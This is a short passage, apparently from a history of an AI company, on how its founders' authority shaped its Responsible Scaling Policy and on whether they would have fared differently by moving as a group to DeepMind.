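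The Responsible Scaling Policy depended even more on the founders' authority. One founder recalls discussing it with Paul Christiano in late 2022, first as a single limit on scaling and then as a series of thresholds. The founders left the design to Christiano because other companies would be less likely to adopt a rule that came from a competitor. They helped with the drafting, but they mainly contributed the power to commit a leading AI company to the policy, which was also the power to loosen it in 2026.

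Amodei had once considered moving to DeepMind. If the whole group had gone there, it would have kept its know-how and had more computers from the start. Work on scaling and human feedback would probably have gone well, as it did at DeepMind without the group. But DeepMind's managers would have decided whether to withhold a chatbot, how long to fund interpretability research and under what conditions to stop a training run. Founding a company affected those decisions more than moving as a group did.
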